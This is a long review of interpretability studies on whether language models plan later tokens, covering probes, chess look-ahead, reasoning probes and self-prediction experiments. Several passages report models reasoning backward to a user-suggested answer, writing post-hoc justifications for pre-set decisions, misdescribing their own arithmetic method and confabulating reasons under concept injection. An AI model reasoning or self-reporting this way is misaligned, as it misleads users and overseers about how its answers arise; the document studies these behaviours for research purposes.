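In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a whole paragraph from a model's hidden states at the blank line before it, which is a single token. Their main model was Llama 3.2 3B, which had written the texts itself. In one method, similar to the transplants in *Future Lens*, they copied the hidden states from every layer into an otherwise empty prompt and let the model continue. In the other, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to a vector that a separate system, SONAR, can turn back into text.

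They scored how similar each decoded paragraph was to the one the model had actually written, with 1 as the maximum. For comparison, they also scored text the model generated from an empty prompt, from the first few tokens of the real paragraph, and from the whole preceding text.

| Source of the paragraph | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Transplanted states | 0.43 |
| First five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
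| Linear map | 0.55 |
| Whole preceding text | 0.82 |

The states at the blank line were thus about as informative as the next five tokens, and they revealed the subject better than the details. A language model judged that 76 percent of the paragraphs from the linear map were at least on a related subject, compared with 51 percent of those written from the first ten real tokens. But only 3 percent of the linear map's paragraphs shared details with some supporting facts, compared with 15 percent for the transplants and 79 percent for paragraphs written from the whole preceding text.

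The comparison with the first few tokens favors the hidden states. A model given only "The process begins with" has no earlier text to indicate what the document is about, whereas the state at the blank line can draw on everything before it. Successive paragraphs usually share a subject, so a fairer baseline would be a prediction of the next paragraph from a summary of the earlier ones. In the study of stories described earlier, probes clearly beat a similar baseline only for the very next event.

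Pochinkov and colleagues addressed part of this problem in a further experiment on Gemma 2 9B, in which the subject changed between paragraphs, for example from blockchain to Mayan architecture. They transplanted states from tokens around the break and measured how closely the resulting text resembled the second paragraph. Across 20 pairs of subjects, the similarity averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. So the state at the break carries the subject of the next paragraph, not just the previous one. But the researchers chose the subjects, so Gemma presumably just had to look up the next one in its instructions, and it seems to have done so only when it reached the break.

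Results for whole documents were weaker. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a map from the end of the prompt to an outline of the full text. The decoded outline matched the subject at least moderately in 54 percent of cases, which is unsurprising because the prompts described the topics to cover. Only 24 percent shared even minimal details with the real outline. The researchers found some planning by their definition, which is the presence of decodable information about later text, but they leave open how much the model depends on that information.

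### Planning in short programs

Computer code is a better place to look for plans because an early choice can determine whether a later line works. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani and colleagues studied the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B on short Python exercises. They looked for features that meet two criteria:

1. The feature's output vector, passed through the model's final step, has a later token among its top candidates.
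2. Subtracting a multiple of this vector at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later token, and removes the later token from the output.

They count the model as planning if a feature meets both conditions, and as improvising if the feature promotes the later token but affects the output only immediately before that token. They give no verdict when the later token already appears in the prompt or when the intervention produces nonsense.

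They examined 60 exercises that the model had solved. They found that it planned in 13 and improvised in 11, and they gave the other 36 neither label. In one exercise, Gemma had to sort a list of pairs by their second element and wrote the argument "key=lambda x: x[1]". When it was about to write the comma before this argument, a feature was already promoting the "1", eight tokens further on. When they suppressed that feature, Gemma closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. The comma depends on the argument that follows it, much as "an" depends on "accountant".

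Some of the other cases are less convincing. In an exercise on tetrahedral numbers, the earliest planning feature was in the model's first layer, at the word "find" in the task description, about 160 tokens before the formula it supposedly helps to plan. Suppressing it made the model write a different, incorrect program that lacked the "2" of the original formula. This meets the criteria, but so would any intervention that disrupted the model's processing of the task enough to produce a different program. Suppressing random features equally strongly would show how often that happens.

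The researchers also gave the 24 classified exercises to the version of Gemma without instruction tuning. It solved all 11 of the improvised ones but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures were spread at random across the 24 exercises, all six would be planned ones about 1.3 percent of the time. However, the planned exercises may be harder. In the tetrahedral exercise, the untuned model had some features promoting the correct "2" and others promoting an incorrect minus sign. Suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the right formula. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves planning but doesn't create it.

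The same method found no planning when the tuned model completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for the rhyming sound and for compulsion, as in "had to grab", combined only at the last word. This agrees with the other evidence that small Gemma models improvise their rhymes.

### Working backward from a suggested answer

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering might plan the answer before it writes the reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku clearly wrote its reasoning toward a particular answer. They gave it a calculation that involved finding the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly, and then multiplying by 5. They also told it that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

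Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which equals 4 when multiplied by 5. In the attribution graph, features for the suggested "4" and for dividing by 5 fed into a feature for 0.8. Suppressing those input features moved Haiku away from that value. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku consistently produced reasoning that ended at the new one. But when they asked for the square root of 0.64, Haiku actually calculated it and gave the right answer whatever the user suggested.

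The cosine case is a clear example of backward planning, because the final answer determined an earlier step. But that answer was in the prompt, so unlike in the "rabbit" example, Haiku did not have to choose its own goal. The cosine case is also artificial, and the researchers already suspected what they would find.

### Can a probe find the answer before the reasoning starts?

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for answers that models reach by themselves. They gave five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, questions with two possible answers, and prompted them to reason first. At the colon in "Let's think step by step:", they averaged the hidden states that preceded each final answer and took the difference:

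w = average state before "yes" − average state before "no"

They then scored new examples by how closely the state pointed in the direction w. The last column below gives the AUC, the chance that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example. Guessing would give 0.5. All figures are averages over the five models.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC |
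|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 78% | 80% | 0.996 |
| Judging social behaviour | 86% | 86% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 72% | 82% | 0.91 |
| Logical deduction | 69% | 78% | 0.75 |

On tasks where written reasoning helped little, the answer was almost perfectly predictable before the model began writing. It was much less predictable on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most.

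On anachronisms, the probe predicted most of Gemma 2 9B's mistakes as well as its correct answers. The model was right 88 percent of the time, so a perfect detector of correct answers would predict the model's answers with an AUC of roughly 0.88. The probe reached 0.999. Predicting which answer the model will give is much more specific than predicting that a hard question will get a long answer.

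Finding the answer at the start of a model's reasoning still doesn't establish a plan, because a model that can answer a question in one pass can do so at the start and again at the end. Similarly, a model can look back at a word and find a rhyme when it needs one. Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and found that at most 20 percent of answers changed in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. This shows that the models seldom needed the reasoning, but they could have worked out the answer again from the question.

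The researchers also steered the models by adding a multiple of w to the hidden states, which changed the answers more often than equally large changes in unrelated directions did. In one example, a model steered toward "yes" wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and answered accordingly. The direction can affect both the answer and the argument for it. But the researchers added it at every token after the prompt, which would push the model toward "yes" whether or not it normally relies on an early decision. Patching only the state at the colon would better test whether the early answer guides what follows.

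Larger reasoning models show a similar difference between easy and hard questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On questions that mostly required recall, probes could find the final answer early in the reasoning, well before someone reading the text could tell what it was. Stopping once the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80 percent with similar accuracy. On difficult science questions, where the researchers describe the reasoning as genuine, stopping early cut it by up to 30 percent.

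Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often switch from changeable guesses to a stable answer in a single step, after which further reasoning leaves the answer's probability unchanged. Because the switch happens partway through the reasoning, the earlier steps may still have produced the answer.

Some decisions seem to come before any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict whether a model would call an outside tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning tokens. Steering changed the decision in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the model's written reasoning often justified the new one.

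### Answers that form during the reasoning

Other experiments found little sign that models have the answer early. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped two Qwen 2.5 models after each step of a school mathematics problem and asked for the answer. Each model gave the right answer after the first step on fewer than 5 percent of the problems it eventually solved.

*Why2Speak* (2026) compares how a model decides whether to intervene with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a predictor that used only the text. With reasoning, the probe at that position did little better than the text-only predictor, and its AUC rose to 0.976 only after the reasoning. The high AUC without reasoning is less surprising because the model presumably writes its decision near the start of its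 response.

This points to a more general problem with probes for answers. Reasoning often mentions several candidates, and just before the model names one, its hidden state has to contain information about that name. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated this from information about the final answer by studying places where a model was about to name a wrong candidate before it had named the right one. At each place they trained one probe to predict the name about to appear and another to predict the final answer.

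In Qwen3.5-4B, on artificial puzzles, the probe for the next name was right 96.6 percent of the time, where chance is 23.4 percent. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1 percent of the time, where chance is 18.6 percent. Subtracting chance from each score gives the difference between them:

(96.6 − 23.4) − (22.1 − 18.6) = 69.7 percentage points

The final answer became easy to predict only when the model was about to write it. Prediction accuracy rose from 18 percent at sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion to 39 percent at four tokens before and 86 percent at one token before.

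Han and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested Qwen3-8B on general knowledge questions, with a probe that could use all the reasoning so far. The final answer was much easier to predict than the next name. The model, task and probe all differed from those in the first experiment, so the researchers can't say which one reversed the result. The task is a plausible reason, because general knowledge questions are often easy to answer in one pass, while on the puzzles a probe at the end of the prompt found no trace of the final answer.

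Cox and colleagues applied their probe before a whole passage of reasoning, not just before the answer, so Han and colleagues' warning applies less to their results. Together, these studies suggest that models often have an answer early when they can work it out without writing anything down. They give much less evidence that a model has the result of a long calculation before it has done the steps.

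### Translating hidden states into words

Probes can detect only the properties researchers train them to predict. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoders avoid this limit by describing a hidden state in ordinary sentences.

The researchers tested the method on the carrot couplet and also on the choice of language, which affects a whole response. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote any of it. In the Russian example, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The model still switched to Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" in the prompt with "champagne", so the word "vodka" wasn't necessary for the switch. The descriptions led the researchers to faulty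 training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

This is good evidence that the language of the response was predictable from the model's internal state. It does not show that the model planned the response, since a mistaken belief about the user could produce a Russian reply without any representation of the reply itself. The descriptions can also contain false details, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

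### Look-ahead in a chess network

In chess, it is much clearer what comes later, because the rules fix the possible moves and many positions have one best line of play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, without the search through possible moves that the full program also uses.

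*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the network as a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a position in its input sequence, much as a language model treats tokens. It takes in one board and outputs a probability for every legal move.

Jenner and colleagues found both correlational and causal evidence that, in many complicated positions, the chess network looks ahead along a line of play to choose its current move. According to Nainani and colleagues, the network represents the best moves up to three turns ahead, counting each player's turn separately. The study by Jenner and colleagues concentrates on unusually complex positions, and it doesn't show that the network compares several lines, which would be closer to planning in the everyday sense. The title of a later study,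 *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior: Learned Priors Override Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), suggests that a network that can look ahead may not always act on the result.

Look-ahead is harder to identify in text than in chess, and perhaps less useful. A chess engine can work out the best reply to a move, so researchers can check whether a chess-playing network represents that reply even if nobody plays it. A paragraph has no single best continuation, so researchers can only check a language model's representations against the words it goes on to write.

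The chess network also outputs just one move, but how good that move is depends heavily on what could follow, so looking ahead helps with its immediate task, just as anticipating "accountant" helps a language model choose "an". The first word of an essay hardly depends on how the essay will end, so a language model has much less reason to work out the ending before it starts. When it reaches the ending, it can read everything it has written. Jenner and colleagues caution that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

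## Is a plan for later tokens a prediction about oneself?

In the carrot couplet, Claude 3.5 Haiku represents "rabbit" at the line break, several words before it writes the word. That representation could be any of the following:

- a forecast of the text: the couplet will continue with a line ending in "rabbit"
- a forecast of the model: Haiku will end the line with "rabbit"
- a cause: something that makes Haiku end the line with "rabbit"

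A plan for a later token could be a forecast of the text, a forecast of the model's own output, or a cause of that output, and more than one of these can be true at once. A forecast of the text is correct if the line ends in "rabbit", whoever writes it, while a forecast of the model is about what that particular system will output. A plan can also cause the later token without being a forecast of it.

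The experiments on Haiku directly support only the third reading. Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" after a line that called for a different rhyme, which made it a poor forecast of how a rhyming couplet would continue. Haiku often ended the next line with "green" anyway, so the injected feature matched what Haiku wrote. Any representation with that much control over the output will tend to be accurate about it, even if it did not develop as a forecast.

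### Intending and predicting

In *Intention*, the philosopher Anscombe (1957) gives the example of someone who says "I am going to fail in this exam". The speaker may be estimating their chances from evidence, such as past marks, or announcing a decision to fail on purpose because they have reasons for wanting to fail. Anscombe thought a theory of intention needed more than an intuitive grasp of this difference.

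In another of Anscombe's examples, a man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man comes home with margarine when his list has butter on it, the mistake is in the shopping, but if the detective's record has butter on it, the mistake is in the record.

In pretraining, a model's internal state works like the detective's record. If the state at a line break favours "rabbit" and the training text has "habit", training changes the weights to fit the text. During sampling, there is no text to fit, and the state helps determine what the text will be, so it works more like the shopping list. The same state can work in both ways because the model uses the same weights to process existing text and to generate new text.

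The comparison is limited because Anscombe ties intention to the reasons a person could give for an action, and no experiment shows that Haiku has such reasons for choosing "rabbit".

Philosophers also disagree about whether a plan includes a prediction. Some hold that intending to do something involves believing one will do it, or even that the intention is itself such a belief. On that view, if "rabbit" were an intention, the third reading would imply the second. Donald Davidson argued that people can act intentionally without knowing that they are succeeding, as when a man writes a will to provide for his children but doubts that it will work. Campbell suggests in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge* that knowing what one is intentionally doing involves intention in the way that ordinary knowledge involves belief. If so, a plan may guide what someone does without a separate prediction.

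Haiku's case looks a little like Davidson's. Its features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, though only one word could end the line. If both features were definite forecasts, at least one was wrong, but both could still influence the line.

### Whose tokens come next?

The model generates the later tokens itself during sampling, but in pretraining they come from other writers, except in any text that the model's predecessors wrote. The hidden state at the line break depends only on the text so far, so it can't reflect this difference unless the earlier text does. After the same first line, the state is identical whether a poet, another model or the model itself writes the second. The same state can therefore be a forecast of a poet's line in pretraining and of the model's own line in sampling.

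How far the two forecasts differ depends on how closely the model's writing resembles the text it learned from. Let c be the first line, m the words in between and w the last word. If model A samples from its own predictions, it ends the line with w at the rate

P_A(w | c) = Σ_m P_A(m | c) · P_A(w | c, m)

If A predicted human verse perfectly, it would end the line with w as often as human authors do, and a forecast of A's output would match a forecast of human verse. The two forecasts differ if A predicts badly, if later training has changed how it writes, or if the software alters the sampling. Suppose 40 percent of human authors would end a certain line with "away", 35 percent with "bay" and 25 percent with "grey". If A always takes its most probable token, it might write "away" every time. A state that gives "away" a probability of 40 percent would then be a good forecast of human verse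 but a poor forecast of A's output.

### What does training reward?

Pretraining gives a model no reason to predict its own writing specifically. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that it can also discourage looking ahead. In their path-finding puzzle, a model in training can look up each step after the first instead of planning the path. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's unintended cues.

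The cheat also makes the first step harder to learn. Finding that step requires tracing the whole path back from the goal, but once the model can fit the later steps by cheating, training on them no longer helps it learn to do this. Suppose tracing the path takes five operations and the model could learn any of five candidates for each. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations, and a combination with even one wrong operation does no better than guessing, so getting most of the operations right doesn't lower the training loss.

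The experiments fit this account. The models learned their training puzzles perfectly, but on new puzzles with d paths they found the right one only about one time in d. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal. Training on the reversed path greatly improved the results. Hiding the earlier steps during training also greatly improved them, but only on some of the easier puzzles.

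Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but have not tested, that something similar happens with stories. An author may decide on a character's backstory and then invent a conflict that the backstory will help resolve. A model in training receives the conflict and the backstory before it has to predict the resolution, so it can learn to write a resolution without learning to set one up.

Training on a model's own outputs changes these incentives. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole response r to a prompt p, the response receives a reward R(r), and training follows the gradient

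E[ R(r) · Σᵢ ∇ log LM(rᵢ ; p, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁) ]

Reinforcement learning multiplies each token's term in the gradient by the reward for the whole response, so an early word gets credit if it leads to a good ending. Pretraining can't do this, as janus pointed out, because the text is fixed. If training rewards a model for complete couplets, it should learn not to end the first line with a word it can't rhyme. Which words those are depends on the model, so it benefits from information about its own later behaviour and not only about poets in general.

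This is a good reason to take seriously Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion that training on a model's own outputs adds pressure to plan. But some related changes don't need such training. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) compares a model's entropy while it reads its own responses with its entropy while it reads other models' responses to the same prompts. Entropy is low when a model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens.

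The open model OLMo-3 32B could be tested at several stages of training. After pretraining alone, it was no more confident about its own text than about other text. After training on example responses, it was more confident about its own text, but only when that text appeared as the assistant's reply. Training on pairs of better and worse responses extended the effect to other formats, and reinforcement learning strengthened it. Neither training on example responses nor training on pairs requires training on the model's own outputs. Recognising one's own text is a different ability from planning it, so these results don't test Hanna and Ameisen's suggestion directly.

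G. and Lindsey tested something closer to planning, using open-ended requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Across 50 responses to each of eight requests, the chat version of Llama-3.1-70B chose from a much narrower range of topics than the base version. When the researchers started the chat model's answer with "Haggis is", the model was less confident about the rest of the answer than when the request had asked for haggis. The base model showed the opposite pattern. The researchers conclude that the chat model chooses a topic before its first token, and that the forced opening conflicts with this choice.

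Even if the model had not stored another food, it could be less confident simply because "Haggis is" is an unlikely way to answer the open request. Choosing the same food repeatedly also doesn't show when the model chooses it.

### Does anything mark the word as the model's own?

The features for planned words don't seem to be specific to the model's own output. Lindsey and colleagues report that the "green" feature they injected is active on the word "green" in various contexts, including misspellings, so Haiku uses the same feature for a word it is reading and a word it may be about to write. The planning features that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3 are similarly general.

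This counts against the second reading but doesn't rule it out. Transcoders split a model's activity into separate features, so even if Haiku represented "rabbit" as its own coming word, "rabbit" and "own" might appear as two features. Where the feature is active could also matter, since "rabbit" at a line break may have a different role from "rabbit" in the middle of a sentence. But that role could be "the word that ends the next line", which would apply equally to a line written by a poet.

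Models contain some information about who wrote the text so far. G. and Lindsey sorted a chat model's hidden states by how surprising the latest token was, and found the directions along which the states changed. The directions for the model's own responses were nearly unrelated to those for responses swapped in from another model, even in the same chat format. However, this information concerns text already written. To support the second reading, researchers would have to find similar information attached to a word not yet written, and show that removing it changes how the model uses the word.

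### A test with three writers

A better test would use lines that different writers would finish differently. Suppose the first line is "The ferry left at break of day,". The original author ends the next line with "bay", which is also the most common ending in verse of this kind. Model A would end it with "away", and model B with "grey".

A probe trained on A's states could predict "away" better than "bay" even if those states contained only a forecast of human verse. If A always writes the word to which it assigns the highest probability, the probe can learn to pick that word from the forecast. Training the probe on human endings would avoid this problem, because it could not learn A's choices from them.

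Researchers could then put the same first line in two places. In one, it follows several of the author's earlier verses, which reveal how the author likes to end a line. In the other, it is part of A's own reply. The table shows which word A's state at the line break should favour.

| What the state contains | In the author's poem | In A's own reply |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast of typical verse | "bay" | "bay" |
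| A's usual ending, whoever is writing | "away" | "away" |
| A forecast of the current writer | "bay" | "away" |

Only the last row shows that A distinguishes its own writing from the author's. Even that could be ordinary text prediction, if A has learned the style of its own replies as it might learn any author's.

Model B serves as a control for this. Researchers would train B on many of A's replies and read its state at the same line break. If r(X→Y) is how often X's state predicts Y's word, A's advantage is

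r(A→A) − r(B→A)

If A's states predict A's endings 60 percent of the time and B's states predict them 45 percent of the time, the advantage is 15 percentage points. Researchers should also run the test with the roles reversed, because A's states might be better at predicting any model's endings. An advantage in both directions, together with the pattern in the last row, would be good evidence that each model's state contains a prediction about that model and not just about the text.

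The test would be harder to run on a base model, which has no format reserved for its own replies. Such a model could identify itself as the writer only from the style or content of the earlier text.

### Has anyone run this comparison?

No published study seems to include the full experiment. The probing experiments by Pal and colleagues, by Dong and colleagues, and in *Where's the Plan?* use only the model's own continuations as targets, so they can't separate the forecasts.

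The closest match is an experiment in *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024). It compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. The researchers used linear probes on layer 28 of 32 to predict tokens up to three steps beyond the next one, both in each model's own text and in text written by the other model.

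The RLHF model's states predicted its own later tokens better than the base model's states predicted the base model's own. But the base model also predicted the RLHF model's text better than the RLHF model predicted the base model's text. Both results would follow if RLHF text were easier to predict, and Li and colleagues give this as the reason for the first result. Showing that a model has an advantage in predicting its own text would require comparing both models' states on the same text. The experiment also did not test predictions of human-written continuations.

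The study also found that the two forecasts differ after RLHF. The RLHF models predicted human text worse than their base versions, even after further training on that text. When reading their own text, they gave their top choice an average probability of nearly 90 percent, compared with well below 70 percent for the base models. Across 100 RLHF responses to the same prompt, the most common ten-word sequence appeared in about 60 on average.

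Li and colleagues describe these repeated passages as an implicit blueprint and argue that a model must be able to predict itself to write long, coherent responses. The repetition makes the responses predictable, but a model that strongly favors certain phrases could produce them each time without representing them in advance. The passages alone are therefore weak evidence of a plan.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, ran something like the control with model B. They trained probes on the hidden states of three models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly. Across all questions, probes on a model's own states usually did no better than probes on another model's states. But two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions and 75 percent of the mathematical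 ones, so a probe could do well by predicting whether the other model would be right.

When the researchers considered only questions where the models differed, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions and none in mathematics. The factual advantage grew in later layers, which fits the idea that each model retrieves different facts from its memory. This is evidence that hidden states contain some information specific to the model, but that information is about whether an answer will be right, not which words the model will write. In a related test of trained self-prediction, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage.

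G. and Lindsey's comparison covered more models. Five chat models each read responses from all five, and each was most confident when it read its own. This can't be because one model's text is easier for all of them to predict. The effect was roughly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. It concerns only predictions of the next token.

Part of the explanation may be that models keep track of how surprising each token is. If a model gave the latest token a probability p, its surprise is S = −log p. With H for the entropy just before that token and ΔH for the change after it, G. and Lindsey found roughly that

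ΔH / H = a · (S − H) / H + β

A token that is more surprising than expected makes the model less confident about the next one. The strength of this effect, a, was similar in the base model and the chat model. β, the change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected, was close to zero except in chat format. There it was clearly negative, meaning the chat model grew more confident after such tokens. Steering the model toward the internal representation of high surprise raised the entropy of its predictions, which shows that this representation has a causal role.

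A model usually assigns higher probability to its own text than to other writers' text, so it could respond differently to its own writing just by comparing each token with its earlier prediction. This comparison uses information about the model itself, but it doesn't require the model to represent itself as the author.

### Is this a self-model?

The argument for calling such a plan a prediction about oneself is that a state such as Haiku's "rabbit" contains information about what the same model will do and helps cause that behaviour. When researchers change the state, both the apparent forecast and the behaviour change. Whether the model has any concept of itself may not matter to someone who wants to know what it is about to write.

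One objection is that the state would be the same if a poet were about to write the line. Nothing yet found in the state distinguishes Haiku from other writers, and it gives no information about Haiku beyond one upcoming word. We would expect a self-model to support more than one kind of prediction, such as which questions the system will get wrong as well as how it will end a line.

The objections seem stronger for base models. "Self-prediction" is a fair name for what a base model does when it writes, because the information is about its own output. But "self-model" suggests that the model represents itself as distinct from other writers, which the evidence on planned words doesn't show. The case is less clear for chat models because they do respond differently to their own text, though surprise may explain much of the difference.

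### Systems meant to have no model of themselves

A developer who wanted a system with no model of itself might remove all text about AI from its training data. The system might then learn nothing about language models and be unable to describe itself as one. It would still learn to prepare for later tokens, because the training signal behind pre-caching doesn't depend on what the text is about. In the sine task from *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, models learned to pre-cache from random numbers. A model trained only on poems from before the invention of computers could learn to prepare a rhyme, and when it generated text, it would be preparing rhymes for its own output.

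Checking the system for features about AI or the word "I" would miss this, because the relevant feature might simply stand for "rabbit".

Myopic training is meant to discourage a model from preparing for later tokens. It makes GPT-2 modestly worse, and the drop in performance seems to grow with model size. But a myopic model could still anticipate "accountant" to choose "an", or compute features for the current token that later positions also use.

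Later reinforcement learning could also bring back some of the incentive, because it rewards early words for the endings they lead to. Myopic training blocks only the path through attention, so the model would still learn to choose early words that lead to rewarded endings. To avoid this, a developer would have to reward each token separately or not use reinforcement learning.

Restricting how the system is used might be easier. If a model only scores or predicts text that others have written, it never forecasts its own output. Li and colleagues suggest combining a model that predicts with a separate model that acts, mainly because RLHF makes models worse at predicting. The predictor would then forecast the other model's text instead of its own, but the combined system would still contain a prediction of what it was about to do.

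## Can a model report what it is about to say?

Asking a model what it is about to say is much easier than finding a plan inside it with probes, patching or transcoders. But the model's answer is also generated text, and may not depend on the hidden states it describes.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 did not match the procedure that Lindsey and colleagues found in its attribution graph. In the graph, some features estimate that the sum is near 92, while others use the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1", and went on to describe the method that schools teach.

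Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through changes to its weights that didn't require it to describe its method.

A planned word might be easier for a model to report than a method. Haiku would only have to name what one of its internal states represents, such as "rabbit", without explaining how that state arose. A model that misreports how it adds could therefore still correctly report how its next line will end.

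### Predicting an answer without giving it

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". They asked about a property of the response because a model could otherwise ignore the question and just complete the phrase. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

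At first, the models did about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

A model could learn to predict its own behavior from so many examples, but so could any other model. The researchers therefore trained other models on the same examples. If a model predicts its own behavior better than those models do, it presumably has some information that they lack.

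| Model making the prediction | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model was better at predicting itself, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. Giving GPT-4o more than 10,000 examples of Llama's behaviour hardly improved its predictions. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was less than one percentage point.

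In another experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about what GPT-4o would do. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. It was therefore not just repeating what it had learned about its old behaviour.

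The method failed on the properties most relevant to planning. The trained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review or the name of a story's main character. GPT-4o also failed to predict the third word of its output. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its response internally and then extracts the property. It can do this in a single pass for a short response like "Fuji", but probably not for a whole story.

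Even the successes don't show that a model can read a stored plan. The model answers the question about its behaviour in one run and responds to the actual prompt in another. When it predicts "u", it has no response in progress and needs no plan for one, because it can work out "Fuji" using the same weights that would produce it in the real task. This would also explain why GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behaviour.

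Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, came closer to asking about a planned word. They asked models to name a particular word in their coming response, such as the second, without special training or written reasoning. The models were right 38 to 60 percent of the time. Across this and three other tasks, models generally predicted their own behavior better than other models did. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time.

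It is unclear how far ahead these predictions reached, because the main text says the researchers asked about words up to the tenth, while the appendix mentions only the first three. Predicting the first word would be less impressive than predicting the tenth, since it is much like ordinary next-token prediction. The test also has the same limitation as Binder and colleagues' experiment, because a model could work out the beginning of its response afresh.

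### Do models know themselves better than outsiders do?

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another objection to these comparisons. Two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, so a model may predict itself better than another model can, even without examining its own states. The study found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves, with no further advantage when they predict themselves.

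Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about how they themselves would behave. Both improved substantially, but each did just as well when trained and tested on the other model's behaviour.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own behaviour with those of an outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, that has the same record of the models' past behaviour. The analyst's predictions had a correlation of 0.28 with what the models did, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions.

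*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Some models might have had an advantage because they could see their own written reasoning, but the effect also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which don't produce such reasoning.

Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. An outsider can learn a model's general tendencies from a record of its past behaviour, whereas a particular word depends more on associations peculiar to that model. But none of these comparisons can show whether a model is reading an earlier state or working out its answer again.

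### A word placed in the model's mouth

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, addressed this problem by asking Claude models about a response they had apparently just given. He showed a model a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but he wrote the reply himself (called prefilling), using an unrelated word such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had said the word on purpose or by accident. The models usually answered, correctly, that they had not meant to say it.

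A model could conclude that it had not intended to write "bread" by rereading the sentence and judging the word unlikely, or by checking the prediction it had computed before the word appeared. To test which, Lindsey injected a vector for "bread" into the hidden states at the original sentence, leaving the text unchanged. Claude Opus 4.1 then tended to accept the word as intended. It also made up reasons for having thought of bread, much as models sometimes write reasoning for an answer they have already chosen.

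Lindsey repeated the test with 50 sentence-word pairs. Injecting the matching concept reduced how often Opus disowned the word by more than injecting an unrelated concept did. Injecting the matching concept after the prefilled word, during the question about it, had no similar effect. Opus was therefore not just responding to "bread" being present somewhere in its activity. It seems to use its state before the reply to judge whether the reply was its own.

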